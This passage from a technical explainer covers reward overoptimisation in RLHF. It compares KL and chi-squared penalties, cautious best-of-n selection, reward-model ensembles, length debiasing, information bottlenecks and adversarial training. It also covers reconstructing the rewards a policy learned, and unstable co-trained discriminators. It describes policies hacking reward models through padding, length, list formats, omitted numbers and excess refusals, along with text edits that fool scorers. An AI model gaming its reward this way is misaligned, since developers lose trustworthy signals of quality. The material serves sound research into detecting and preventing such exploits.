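KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, which is only 6.9 when an answer becomes 1,000 times as probable, while χ² divergence uses the ratio itself. In the heavy-tail example, some answers became a billion times as probable under the policy. The KL divergence was 0.020 nats, but the χ² divergence was about one million.

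The ratio is a useful thing to penalise because it limits how far errors can grow. Let e be the reward model's error on an answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most

√( (1 + χ²) · E_ref[e²] )

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's answers. If the typical (root-mean-square) error on those answers is 0.1 and χ² is 8, the average error after training is at most 0.3. KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because a policy can concentrate on rare answers with large errors at little cost.

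The table compares the best policy under each penalty in the three-answer example, where A and B are common and correctly scored, while C is rare, bad and overrated. It follows the convention in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) of halving χ².

| Penalty coefficient β | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C with KL | 0.130 | 0.438 | 0.943 |
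| Probability of C with χ² | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.155 |
| True reward with KL | 0.787 | 0.673 | 0.429 |
| True reward with χ² | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.823 |

The same coefficient doesn't mean the same strength for both penalties, so the fairest comparison is between the highest true reward reached with each, which is 0.79 with KL and 0.86 with χ². Under χ², probability grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so the policy can stop giving B before C takes over.

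However, χ² also holds back rare answers that deserve their high scores. If C really were worth 1.2, the policy's true reward at β = 0.05 would be 1.18 with KL but only 0.95 with χ².

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method by changing one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If the rewards span a range of R, the best policy under their method makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as probable as it was before training. Under a KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). For R = 0.6 and β = 0.05, the limit is 13 with their method and about 163,000 with the KL penalty.

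A policy trained with the new penalty provably does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the comparison data cover well. In one example, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time and two rare answers, one excellent and one bad, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. In about 14% of cases the data contain neither rare answer, so the reward model may score the bad one as excellent. If it does, then with 10,000 comparisons and a penalty weight β of 0.01, a KL-penalised policy gives the bad answer almost every time. The new penalty keeps that answer's probability below 1%.

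Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee for any proxy that correlates with the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages over the reference policy's answers, and call them T (true) and P (proxy). If their correlation is ρ, then

P = ρ · T + √(1 − ρ²) · E

where E is the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. Over the reference policy's answers, E has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training can raise its average, but by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality only by √χ² at most. Therefore

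gain in T ≥ ( gain in P − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ) / ρ

In the three-answer example, this guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.07 at the χ² peak. The actual rise is 0.12.

When Laidlaw and colleagues tried this penalty on a language model, the advantage over KL was small. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, a difference smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

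For agents that act over many steps, the penalty has to compare the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions, because small changes in behaviour can lead to very different situations. Estimating this divergence requires a discriminator trained alongside the policy. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward from −72,600 to −47,600, while a KL penalty on actions alone didn't improve it. A language model that gives one answer per prompt doesn't need the discriminator.

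### Limiting each part of the reward

Some developers add up several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for style. Each score may stop tracking quality at a different level, and a single penalty on the policy can't take this into account. Constrained RLHF, which Fu and colleagues describe as a way to keep optimisation where the reward model is reliable, can give each score its own limit:

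maximise Σ E[r_i] subject to E[r_i] ≤ θ_i for every i

A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each score a weight of 1 − μ_i. While a score's average is above its limit θ_i, the algorithm raises μ_i, which lowers the weight. When the average is below the limit, the algorithm lowers μ_i, though never below zero. When μ_i is 1, the score has no effect on the training objective, and when μ_i is above 1, the policy is rewarded for lowering the score.

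The method guards against pushing one score too far, but it limits averages, so individual answers can still exceed the limit. If the limit is 2, a policy can meet it with 95% of answers at 1.8 and 5% at 5.8, and that 5% may all be exploits. The developer also has to find the limits. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

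### Choosing more cautiously among sampled answers

With best-of-n sampling, a developer can hold the policy back without retraining it, by choosing a smaller n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this hedging in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It guards against the selection effect described earlier, which they compare to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

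Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer, and suppose the average true quality at u is u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score for most answers but falls to zero at the very top. The average quality under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

This is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.82 for n = 10, and falls back to 0.49 for n = 100, so best-of-100 is no better than picking an answer at random.

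Khalaf and colleagues study two gentler alternatives. Soft best-of-n samples n answers and chooses answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ · r_i). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of answers at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its policy is very close to the ideal KL-penalised policy π*. When both policies have the same expected proxy reward and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats.

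The HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero among the chosen answers. Below that value, answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average, and above it they are worse.

In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n with the same n. In another test, they trained small proxies on labels from a gold model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the proxy was hackable, a well-chosen λ let soft best-of-n reach the peak without the later decline. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice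 was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

The model still has to generate several answers to every user request, and the calibration requires true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a stronger but more expensive judge, which would also make errors.

### Can these methods raise the peak, and how does one find it?

Most of the evidence, including the KL result of Gao and colleagues, suggests that holding the policy back doesn't raise the best quality it can reach. Fu and colleagues report that their sigmoid had a limited effect on the win rate of the best saved copy. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the exact stopping time mattered less. The χ² penalty is the most plausible exception, because it changes which answers gain probability as well as how much they gain. It clearly raises the peak in the three-answer example, but its measured advantage on a language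 model is too small to settle the question.

A developer can't locate the peak from the proxy reward alone. Suppose the developer of the three-answer policy can't reliably judge C. A KL-penalised policy should stop near β = 0.24 if C is worth 0.4, but there is no reason to stop if C is worth the 1.2 that the reward model gives it. The proxy scores and KL divergences are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on them can be right in both.

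Existing rules therefore either use outside information or are only heuristics. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when the shaped reward levels off, which in their runs happened while the win rate was still high. But a sigmoid levels off whenever scores get high enough, whether or not the answers are good. Aouad and colleagues' scaling law describes how a KL budget grows but not how large it should be, and they used a gold model to locate the peaks in their own experiments. Huang and colleagues note that the ideal coefficient for their method depends on unknown true rewards, so it is unclear how to choose it from data.

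Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires less information, because a developer can estimate the correlation ρ by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers, without rating any from the trained policy. But the resulting limit is very conservative. For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If ρ is 0.75 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the guaranteed gain is largest at n = 5 and disappears after n = 15, although quality may keep rising at much larger n.

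To get closer to the peak, a developer has to measure the quality of the optimised policy's own answers, using people or a judge more reliable than the reward model. This takes fewer measurements for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, because Khalaf and colleagues prove that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. If careful measurements show quality rising and then falling, the developer has passed the only peak and can search between the settings already tested. The theorem doesn't cover PPO training, where an early decline could be temporary.

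## Can a fixed reward model be made harder to exploit?

Developers can make a fixed reward model harder to exploit before they train a policy on it. Unlike most ways of constraining the policy, this can raise the policy's peak quality. But no known method removes every exploit. Combining several reward models cancels errors that only some of them make but leaves the errors they share. Most other methods target a bias or an attack that the developer already knows about.

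### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Suppose an ensemble of three scores two answers to a prompt, one accurate and one padded, and Model 3 greatly overrates the padded one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
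| Padded answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.14 |

Ranking by the mean selects the padded answer, because one large error outweighs two low scores. Ranking by the minimum, or by the mean minus the standard deviation, selects the accurate answer. These two rules are pessimistic because they penalise disagreement between the models, whereas some exploration methods reward it. But if only Model 3 gave an unusually good answer a high score, both rules would reject it.

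Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which comparison data doesn't provide. If we subtract 3 from both of Model 3's scores, its predictions stay the same, but the minimum becomes −2.1 for the accurate answer and −0.3 for the padded one, so the padded answer scores higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

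Early evidence was encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million parameters. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

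With best-of-n sampling, the gold score never fell as n increased to 12,500 when the reward was the minimum of the ensemble's scores or their mean minus half their variance. With the plain mean, it fell when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Pessimistic scores reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A small penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

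### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons and were less optimistic. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

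Ensembles with separately pretrained members did best. With best-of-n sampling on summaries, such an ensemble had a win rate of 90% against the supervised model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked about as well as combining them with more pessimistic rules.

No ensemble stopped exploits that all its members rewarded. In an assistant task, about 50% of answers used a certain list format after PPO, while only about 8% did in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

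In the example above, a shared error might give the padded answer scores of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4. Its mean would be 1.5, its minimum 1.4 and its mean minus standard deviation 1.42, so it would win under every rule. Policy training moves answers far from the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty there, and that all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

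The two studies probably disagree partly because they measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues used a gold model, which can't reveal errors it shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this problem when their larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, detected less hacking than PaLM 2, a language model that had not been exposed to that data.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove how much adding reward models to an ensemble can help. Suppose each model's error has a part shared by all the models and an independent part that averages zero. Averaging n models shrinks the independent part in proportion to 1/√n, so 25 models reduce it to a fifth, but the shared part stays the same.

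Even without a shared error, the guarantee is loose when the KL penalty is weak. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the worst-case bound multiplies the remaining error by about 5 billion. Real ensembles may do far better than this bound, but a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many models are enough.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ensembles need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a design that needs less of both, which gives a single network several output heads and uses the lowest of their scores to moderate the reward.

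WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines several reward models into one by averaging their weights. The developer first fine-tunes copies of the same initial model with different training settings, such as the learning rate. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. The copies must share their pretraining, because the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. WARM therefore can't use the more diverse kind of ensemble that did best in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

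*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM on a bias that every reward model in the comparison rewarded. Under PPO, the share of biased answers rose fastest with WARM and reached 100%, although the policy's win rate also rose above 90%. The bias grew more slowly with InfoRM, described below, and with RRM, which adds comparisons with irrelevant answers to the training data. But their win rates reached only 64% and 70%, so part of their apparent resistance may be slower learning. With best-of-n sampling, the bias grew almost identically under all three.

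*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages a single reward model's scores over several scoring instructions and several settings of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the final layers. With six instructions and 12 dropout settings, accuracy on one dataset rose from 64.3% to 75.5%. Adding a scoring instruction without any averaging raised it to 73.0%, so most of the improvement came from describing the task in the instruction.

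In a PPO test with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with PIRA. Using six instructions takes six times as much computation, while dropout averaging adds only about 7%.

### Separating length from quality

When a developer knows which feature a reward model overrates, it may be possible to remove that feature from the score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this for length with a reward model that has two output heads, one for quality and one for length. During reward-model training, the sum of the two scores has to predict people's choices under the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An additional loss separates the heads:

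|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score doesn't correlate with length. Suppose a long answer beats a short one by 1.5 points, with 1.1 from the length head and 0.4 from the quality head. Once the developer discards the length head, the policy gains only 0.4 points by giving the long answer.

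Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. They compared the best win scores that policies reached at each answer length, so that longer answers wouldn't distort the evaluation. Policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, both under PPO and under ReMax, a simpler algorithm, even though the ordinary model got more tuning, including reward clipping and length penalties.

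Even if the quality score and answer length are uncorrelated in the training data, they may be correlated in the policy's later answers. The score can also depend on length in a way that correlation misses, for example by being higher for both very short and very long answers. If long answers really are better on average, forcing the correlation to zero removes some information about quality. Training may also push the policy towards other biases. For instance, the length penalty tested by Lamparth and colleagues made answers shorter but more overconfident.

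### Keeping only information that predicts preferences

InfoRM tries to remove irrelevant features without a list of them. It compresses each answer into a short vector with added noise and calculates the score from that vector alone. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the training objective, which for each comparison is

log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) − β · (information cost of both answers)

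The information penalty is the KL divergence between the vector's distribution and a fixed normal distribution. Here β is the weight on this penalty, not on the policy's drift. Storing any detail about an answer raises the penalty, so training keeps a detail only if it improves prediction of the labels enough to outweigh the increase. This method is called an information bottleneck.

The bottleneck should remove accidental patterns, but not a bias in the labels themselves. If people consistently choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck should keep it. The results of *Alignment Tampering* fit this explanation.

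The 2025 work extends the original 2024 method with a way to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers lay unusually far from the supervised model's answers in the compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much ordinary answers vary in each direction:

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the answer's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's vectors. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 in the first direction but 5 in the second. If the vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least this far from the mean.

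The detection measure, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, is the share of the policy's answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. About 1% of ordinary answers would fall below that threshold, so a developer should look for a rise well above 1%. Miao and colleagues use the measure to decide when to stop training early and to choose training settings. They also add a penalty proportional to D to the policy's training objective.

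The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred answers from a Llama 2 7B policy trained with InfoRM to those from policies trained in other ways. Each entry gives InfoRM's wins, ties and losses as percentages on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

| Opponent's training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
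| Ensemble, mean | 49.2 / 35.5 / 15.3 | 54.3 / 33.9 / 11.8 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 44.0 / 38.3 / 17.7 | 49.1 / 34.6 / 16.3 |
| WARM | 61.1 / 26.6 / 12.3 | 56.5 / 32.6 / 10.9 |

InfoRM won every comparison here, but it only narrowly beat an ordinary KL penalty on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B, the KL penalty won the harmlessness comparison by 37.8% to 29.7%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM helped the Llama policy a little on helpfulness (28.2% wins and 24.2% losses against InfoRM alone) and more on harmlessness (39.2% wins and 16.3% losses).

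To test the detection measure, the study also used GPT-4 to decide which answers counted as hacked, based on a list of common patterns, so it can't show how well the measure catches exploits that GPT-4 would miss. The distance penalty would also discourage an unusually good answer if it were far from the supervised model's answers.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training finds inputs that fool a reward model and adds them to its training data. In Adv-RM, a method Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2025, a separate policy learns to produce poor, unusual answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer then trains the reward model on those answers before using it.

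Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, construct the attacks by editing text. They misspell, delete or duplicate words, swap tokens that the model's gradients identify as promising, and insert irrelevant sentences. An edit of this kind should never raise the score, so training adds a penalty when it does:

w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

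If an edit raises a score from 1.0 to 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w. There is no penalty if the edit lowers the score. Another method slightly shifts each token's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the training loss.

The researchers tested the result by using up to 512 rounds of edits to try to make rejected answers outscore chosen ones. Failed attacks count as 512 in the average number of edits, shown in brackets. Attacks that inserted sentences counted as successful if they raised the score of a chosen answer at all.

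| | Ordinary reward model | Trained on combined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted irrelevant sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Average accuracy on answer pairs | 63.3% | 62.9% |

Training on combined attacks made most attacks harder but far from impossible. It helped least against plausible word substitutions, which were not among the training attacks. Defences against one kind of attack often transferred poorly to another. For example, training only on gradient-guided swaps barely reduced the success rate of inserted sentences, from 2.33% to 2.04%.

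Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies on both kinds of reward model. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the policy with the adversarially trained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%. At 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The improvement is statistically significant but modest.

The adversarially trained reward models also led to less KL divergence per token, and the strongest version led to the least. This alone would be weak evidence of less hacking, since a policy can also drift less because it learns less. But the answers were also better, which suggests that less of the policies' drift came from exploits.

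### Reward models that reason or follow rules

A reward model can also write out an assessment before it gives a score, or check an answer against explicit rules. Reasoning makes scoring slower, as Xue notes, but should help when the answer contains an error that a quick impression would miss. Rules limit what earns a reward, although a policy can still exploit a vague rule or a judge that accepts superficial compliance. (Some developers also revise the rules during the run, which makes the reward model a co-trained one.)

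*AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from a language model's reasoning and rewards answers for following them. In tests with Llama 3 8B, policies trained with and without these rules had similar win rates at first. After step 52, the win rate stayed high with AutoRule but fell with the ordinary reward, even when a length penalty was added. Another version of the ordinary reward, also designed to control length, avoided this decline on the same kind of prompts without using rules. Each evaluation used only 128 prompts, so the win rates have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The result shows that rules can delay or prevent a decline in one setting, but not that reasoning reward models in general resist optimisation.

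### Reconstructing the reward after training

A developer can also look for exploits after training by working out what reward the policy seems to maximize. This is possible because the formula for the best policy π* can be solved for the reward, as in DPO.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this reward from samples alone. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained policy and four from the policy before RLHF, then train a network to identify which answer came from the trained policy. They use the network's score as the reconstructed reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and actual scores was 0.81 to 0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were nearly as good as the original trained policies, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons against them.

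To find the exploits, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features. This splits each reconstructed score into contributions from separate features. They compare the contributions on known hacked answers with those on ordinary answers and flag features whose contributions are at least two standard deviations higher than usual. For a policy that wrote overly long answers, this identified 22 features, which involved elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

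The flagged features gave hacked answers a higher score than ordinary ones in 86% to 91% of random pairs, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward. Beigi and colleagues also retrained policies with a reward that subtracts these features' contributions. In a gold-model test, this reduced the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41, while InfoRM reduced it to 1.08. In another test, the policy refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%.

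The reconstructed reward shows what training changed, but not which changes were bad. To identify the bad ones, the developer needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so the method is of little use against an exploit that nobody has noticed. The repaired reward is also fixed, so a model trained further on it could find new ways to exploit it.

### Why accuracy on answer pairs says little about robustness

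Benchmarks usually measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They ignore the size of the difference, which policy training depends on. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent large errors in this difference either. If one answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. It is 0.0025 for a gap of 6 points and 0.000006 for a gap of 12. The extra 6 points hardly affect the loss and don't affect accuracy, but at β = 1 they multiply the winning answer's probability relative to the other by about 400.

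Experiments also show that reward models can differ in important ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Wang, Du and colleagues tested two equally accurate reward models, and the language models trained with them learned opposite exploits. In the work of Tamber and colleagues, the more robust reward model was slightly less accurate.

An average over many pairs can also hide a serious failure behind easy cases. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, studied a reward model called Robometer, which scores a simulated robot's attempts to open the middle drawer of a cabinet from camera images. It scored a success above a failure in 85% of pairs. But when the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 53.9%, little better than chance. These failures made up about 17% of all failures, and the figure for the rest was about 91%, so

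0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. When the reward was actual task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

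Luo and colleagues propose a better test, based on the same reasoning as the sycophancy condition of Shapira and colleagues. Before training, the developer samples the policy's behaviour, labels the failures of interest and compares their average score with that of the behaviour they could replace. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, while all attempts averaged 0.32, so the test predicts that training will make these failures more common. Its predictions were right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. But the test only covers failures that the developer can label and the initial policy already produces.

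For language models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a way to estimate, without any training, how good the answers favoured by optimisation would be. The developer samples answers from the reference policy, scores them with both the proxy and a more reliable judge, and weights each answer by exp(proxy score/β). The weighted average of the judge's scores estimates the true reward of the policy that maximises the proxy score under a KL penalty.

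In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the reward model ranked 92% of pairs correctly. This test would predict a gain in true reward of 0.04 at β = 0.2 but a loss of 0.31 at β = 0.05. The test usually needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt in the researchers' experiments, though its estimates were less reliable with weak penalties. If C had a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. A developer has to search for such answers with attacks or strong optimisation, then judge them with something other than the reward model under test.

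## What is internally rewarded learning, and why is it unstable?

In internally rewarded reinforcement learning (IRRL), the policy and the network that rewards it train together. Training can be unstable because a half-trained network gives noisy rewards, which slow the policy's learning, and a poor policy produces poor training data for the network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) named this setting in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* and proposed a simple change to the reward that makes training more stable.

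### How the setting works

Each round of training starts with a label y, drawn from a known distribution p(y) called the prior. The agent then produces a trajectory τ that depends on the label and consists of the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes. A discriminator receives the trajectory and assigns a probability to each possible label. A reward function converts the probability of the correct label, q(y|τ), into a reward for the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to earn more reward, and supervised learning updates the discriminator to assign higher probabilities to correct labels.

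The policy therefore earns reward for behaviour that makes the label easy to identify. Li and colleagues studied three tasks of this kind.

In digit recognition, the label is the handwritten digit in a 60 by 60 pixel image that also contains four fragments of other digits as clutter. The policy chooses where to look, but each glimpse covers only 4 by 4 pixels, so after 18 moves it has seen at most about 8% of the image. It earns reward if the discriminator can recognise the digit from these glimpses. The task comes from *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014).

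In skill discovery, the label is an arbitrary number from 0 to 127. An agent starts in the corner of a grid world with four rooms and 104 squares, receives a label and takes 20 steps. The discriminator receives only the agent's final square. The policy earns reward if different labels lead to different squares, regardless of which label goes with which square. The agent can reach all but one of the squares in that time, so at most 103 labels can each have their own square.

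In object counting, a simulated humanoid robot must count objects of a given kind, such as small blue cubes, on a table where larger objects often hide them. It can move around the table in steps of 30 degrees, up to six times, or stop and let the discriminator output a count. This extends a task from *Robotic Occlusion Reasoning for Efficient Object Existence Prediction* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), where the robot only had to determine whether an object was there.

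In all three tasks, the policy and the discriminator both benefit when the discriminator assigns a high probability to the correct label. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call this a cooperative communication game in which the policy encodes the label as a trajectory and the discriminator decodes it.

### When the policy has to fool the discriminator

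In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the two networks also learn together, but their objectives conflict. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed the method for tasks where a developer has recordings of an expert but no reward. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the expert, the reward is

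r = −log(1 − D)

(Ho and Ermon's own formula looks different because their D is the probability that the action came from the policy.)

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates one round of training with example scores. At first, the discriminator gives the expert's trajectory a score of 0.9 and the policy's a score of 0.3. The policy improves until its trajectories score 0.7, which raises its reward from 0.36 to 1.20. The discriminator then trains on the new trajectories and lowers their score to 0.5, so the reward falls to 0.69 although the policy behaves as before.

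If GAIL succeeds completely, the policy's behaviour matches the expert's, so even the best possible discriminator always outputs a 50% probability that the behaviour came from the expert. In the cooperative tasks, success means the discriminator is nearly always right.

GAIL can work very well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, running with a humanoid body, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised imitation never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Guo, Oh and colleagues (2018) showed in *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* that the method doesn't need an expert. They used the agent's own highest-reward trajectories as the examples, and this improved PPO on most of their simulated robot tasks.

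But training is often unstable. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured this instability in a related method that taught a simulated humanoid to walk. They stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million training samples but kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanged policy still varied widely, though less when the policy had trained longer. Diwan and colleagues explain that a discriminator is fairly accurate on the expert's movements and the policy's recent ones, but gives arbitrary outputs for any others. Each policy update can produce such movements.

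A discriminator can also fail by learning too quickly or too slowly. When Diwan and colleagues retrained a discriminator against a frozen policy, it reached perfect accuracy within 75 updates. It then scored all the policy's movements close to zero, so the reward no longer distinguished better movements from worse ones. The divergence penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues also needs a discriminator when agents act over many steps. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) found that their original code updated this discriminator so few times that its loss in a traffic simulation stayed near its starting value of 1.4, about what it would get by always answering 50%.

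The same problem arises with language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single discriminator update per policy update makes the reward noisy and easier to hack. Its method updates the discriminator several times per policy update, trains it on both old and new examples, and limits the size of the rewards.

Such limits help because GAIL's reward has no upper bound. It rises from 2.3 when D is 0.9 to 6.9 when D is 0.999. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that discriminators often become overconfident early in training and give poor actions scores close to 1, which causes huge spikes in the reward. The formula that converts a discriminator's output into a reward can therefore make the discriminator's errors much more harmful, and Li and colleagues set out to improve this part of IRRL.

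### The logarithmic reward

The standard reward in skill discovery comes from mutual information, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about its label:

I(y; τ) = E[ log p(y|τ) − log p(y) ]

Here p(y|τ) is the probability an ideal discriminator would assign to the correct label. Mutual information is zero if the trajectory and the label are independent, and largest if the trajectory determines the label.

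Nobody has the ideal discriminator, so the learned one takes its place. This substitution can only lower the average, because

E[log p(y|τ)] − E[log q(y|τ)] = E[ KL( p(·|τ) ‖ q(·|τ) ) ] ≥ 0

The average of log q(y|τ) − log p(y) is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the policy pushes the bound up, and training the discriminator brings it closer to the true value. The resulting reward is

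r_log = log q(y|τ) − log p(y)

With 128 equally likely labels, this reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance and log 128 (4.85 nats) when it is certain of the correct label. The reward is negative when q is below 1/128, and it has no lower limit. Strouse and colleagues exponentiate the average reward to get an effective number of skills, so an average of 3.4 nats corresponds to about 30 skills.

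A simpler reward is 1 if the discriminator gives the correct label the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This accuracy reward doesn't depend on how confident the discriminator is. With ten labels, the reward is 1 whether the correct label narrowly leads with 15% or has 99%.

### Reward noise and the linear reward

Reward noise is the difference between the reward from the learned discriminator and the reward from an ideal one. For the logarithmic reward, it is log q(y|τ) − log p(y|τ).

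To see how the formula for the reward affects the noise, Li and colleagues consider rewards of the form g(q) − g(p(y)), where g is any increasing function. Write p for the ideal probability p(y|τ), and let δ = q − p be the discriminator's error. A second-order Taylor approximation gives

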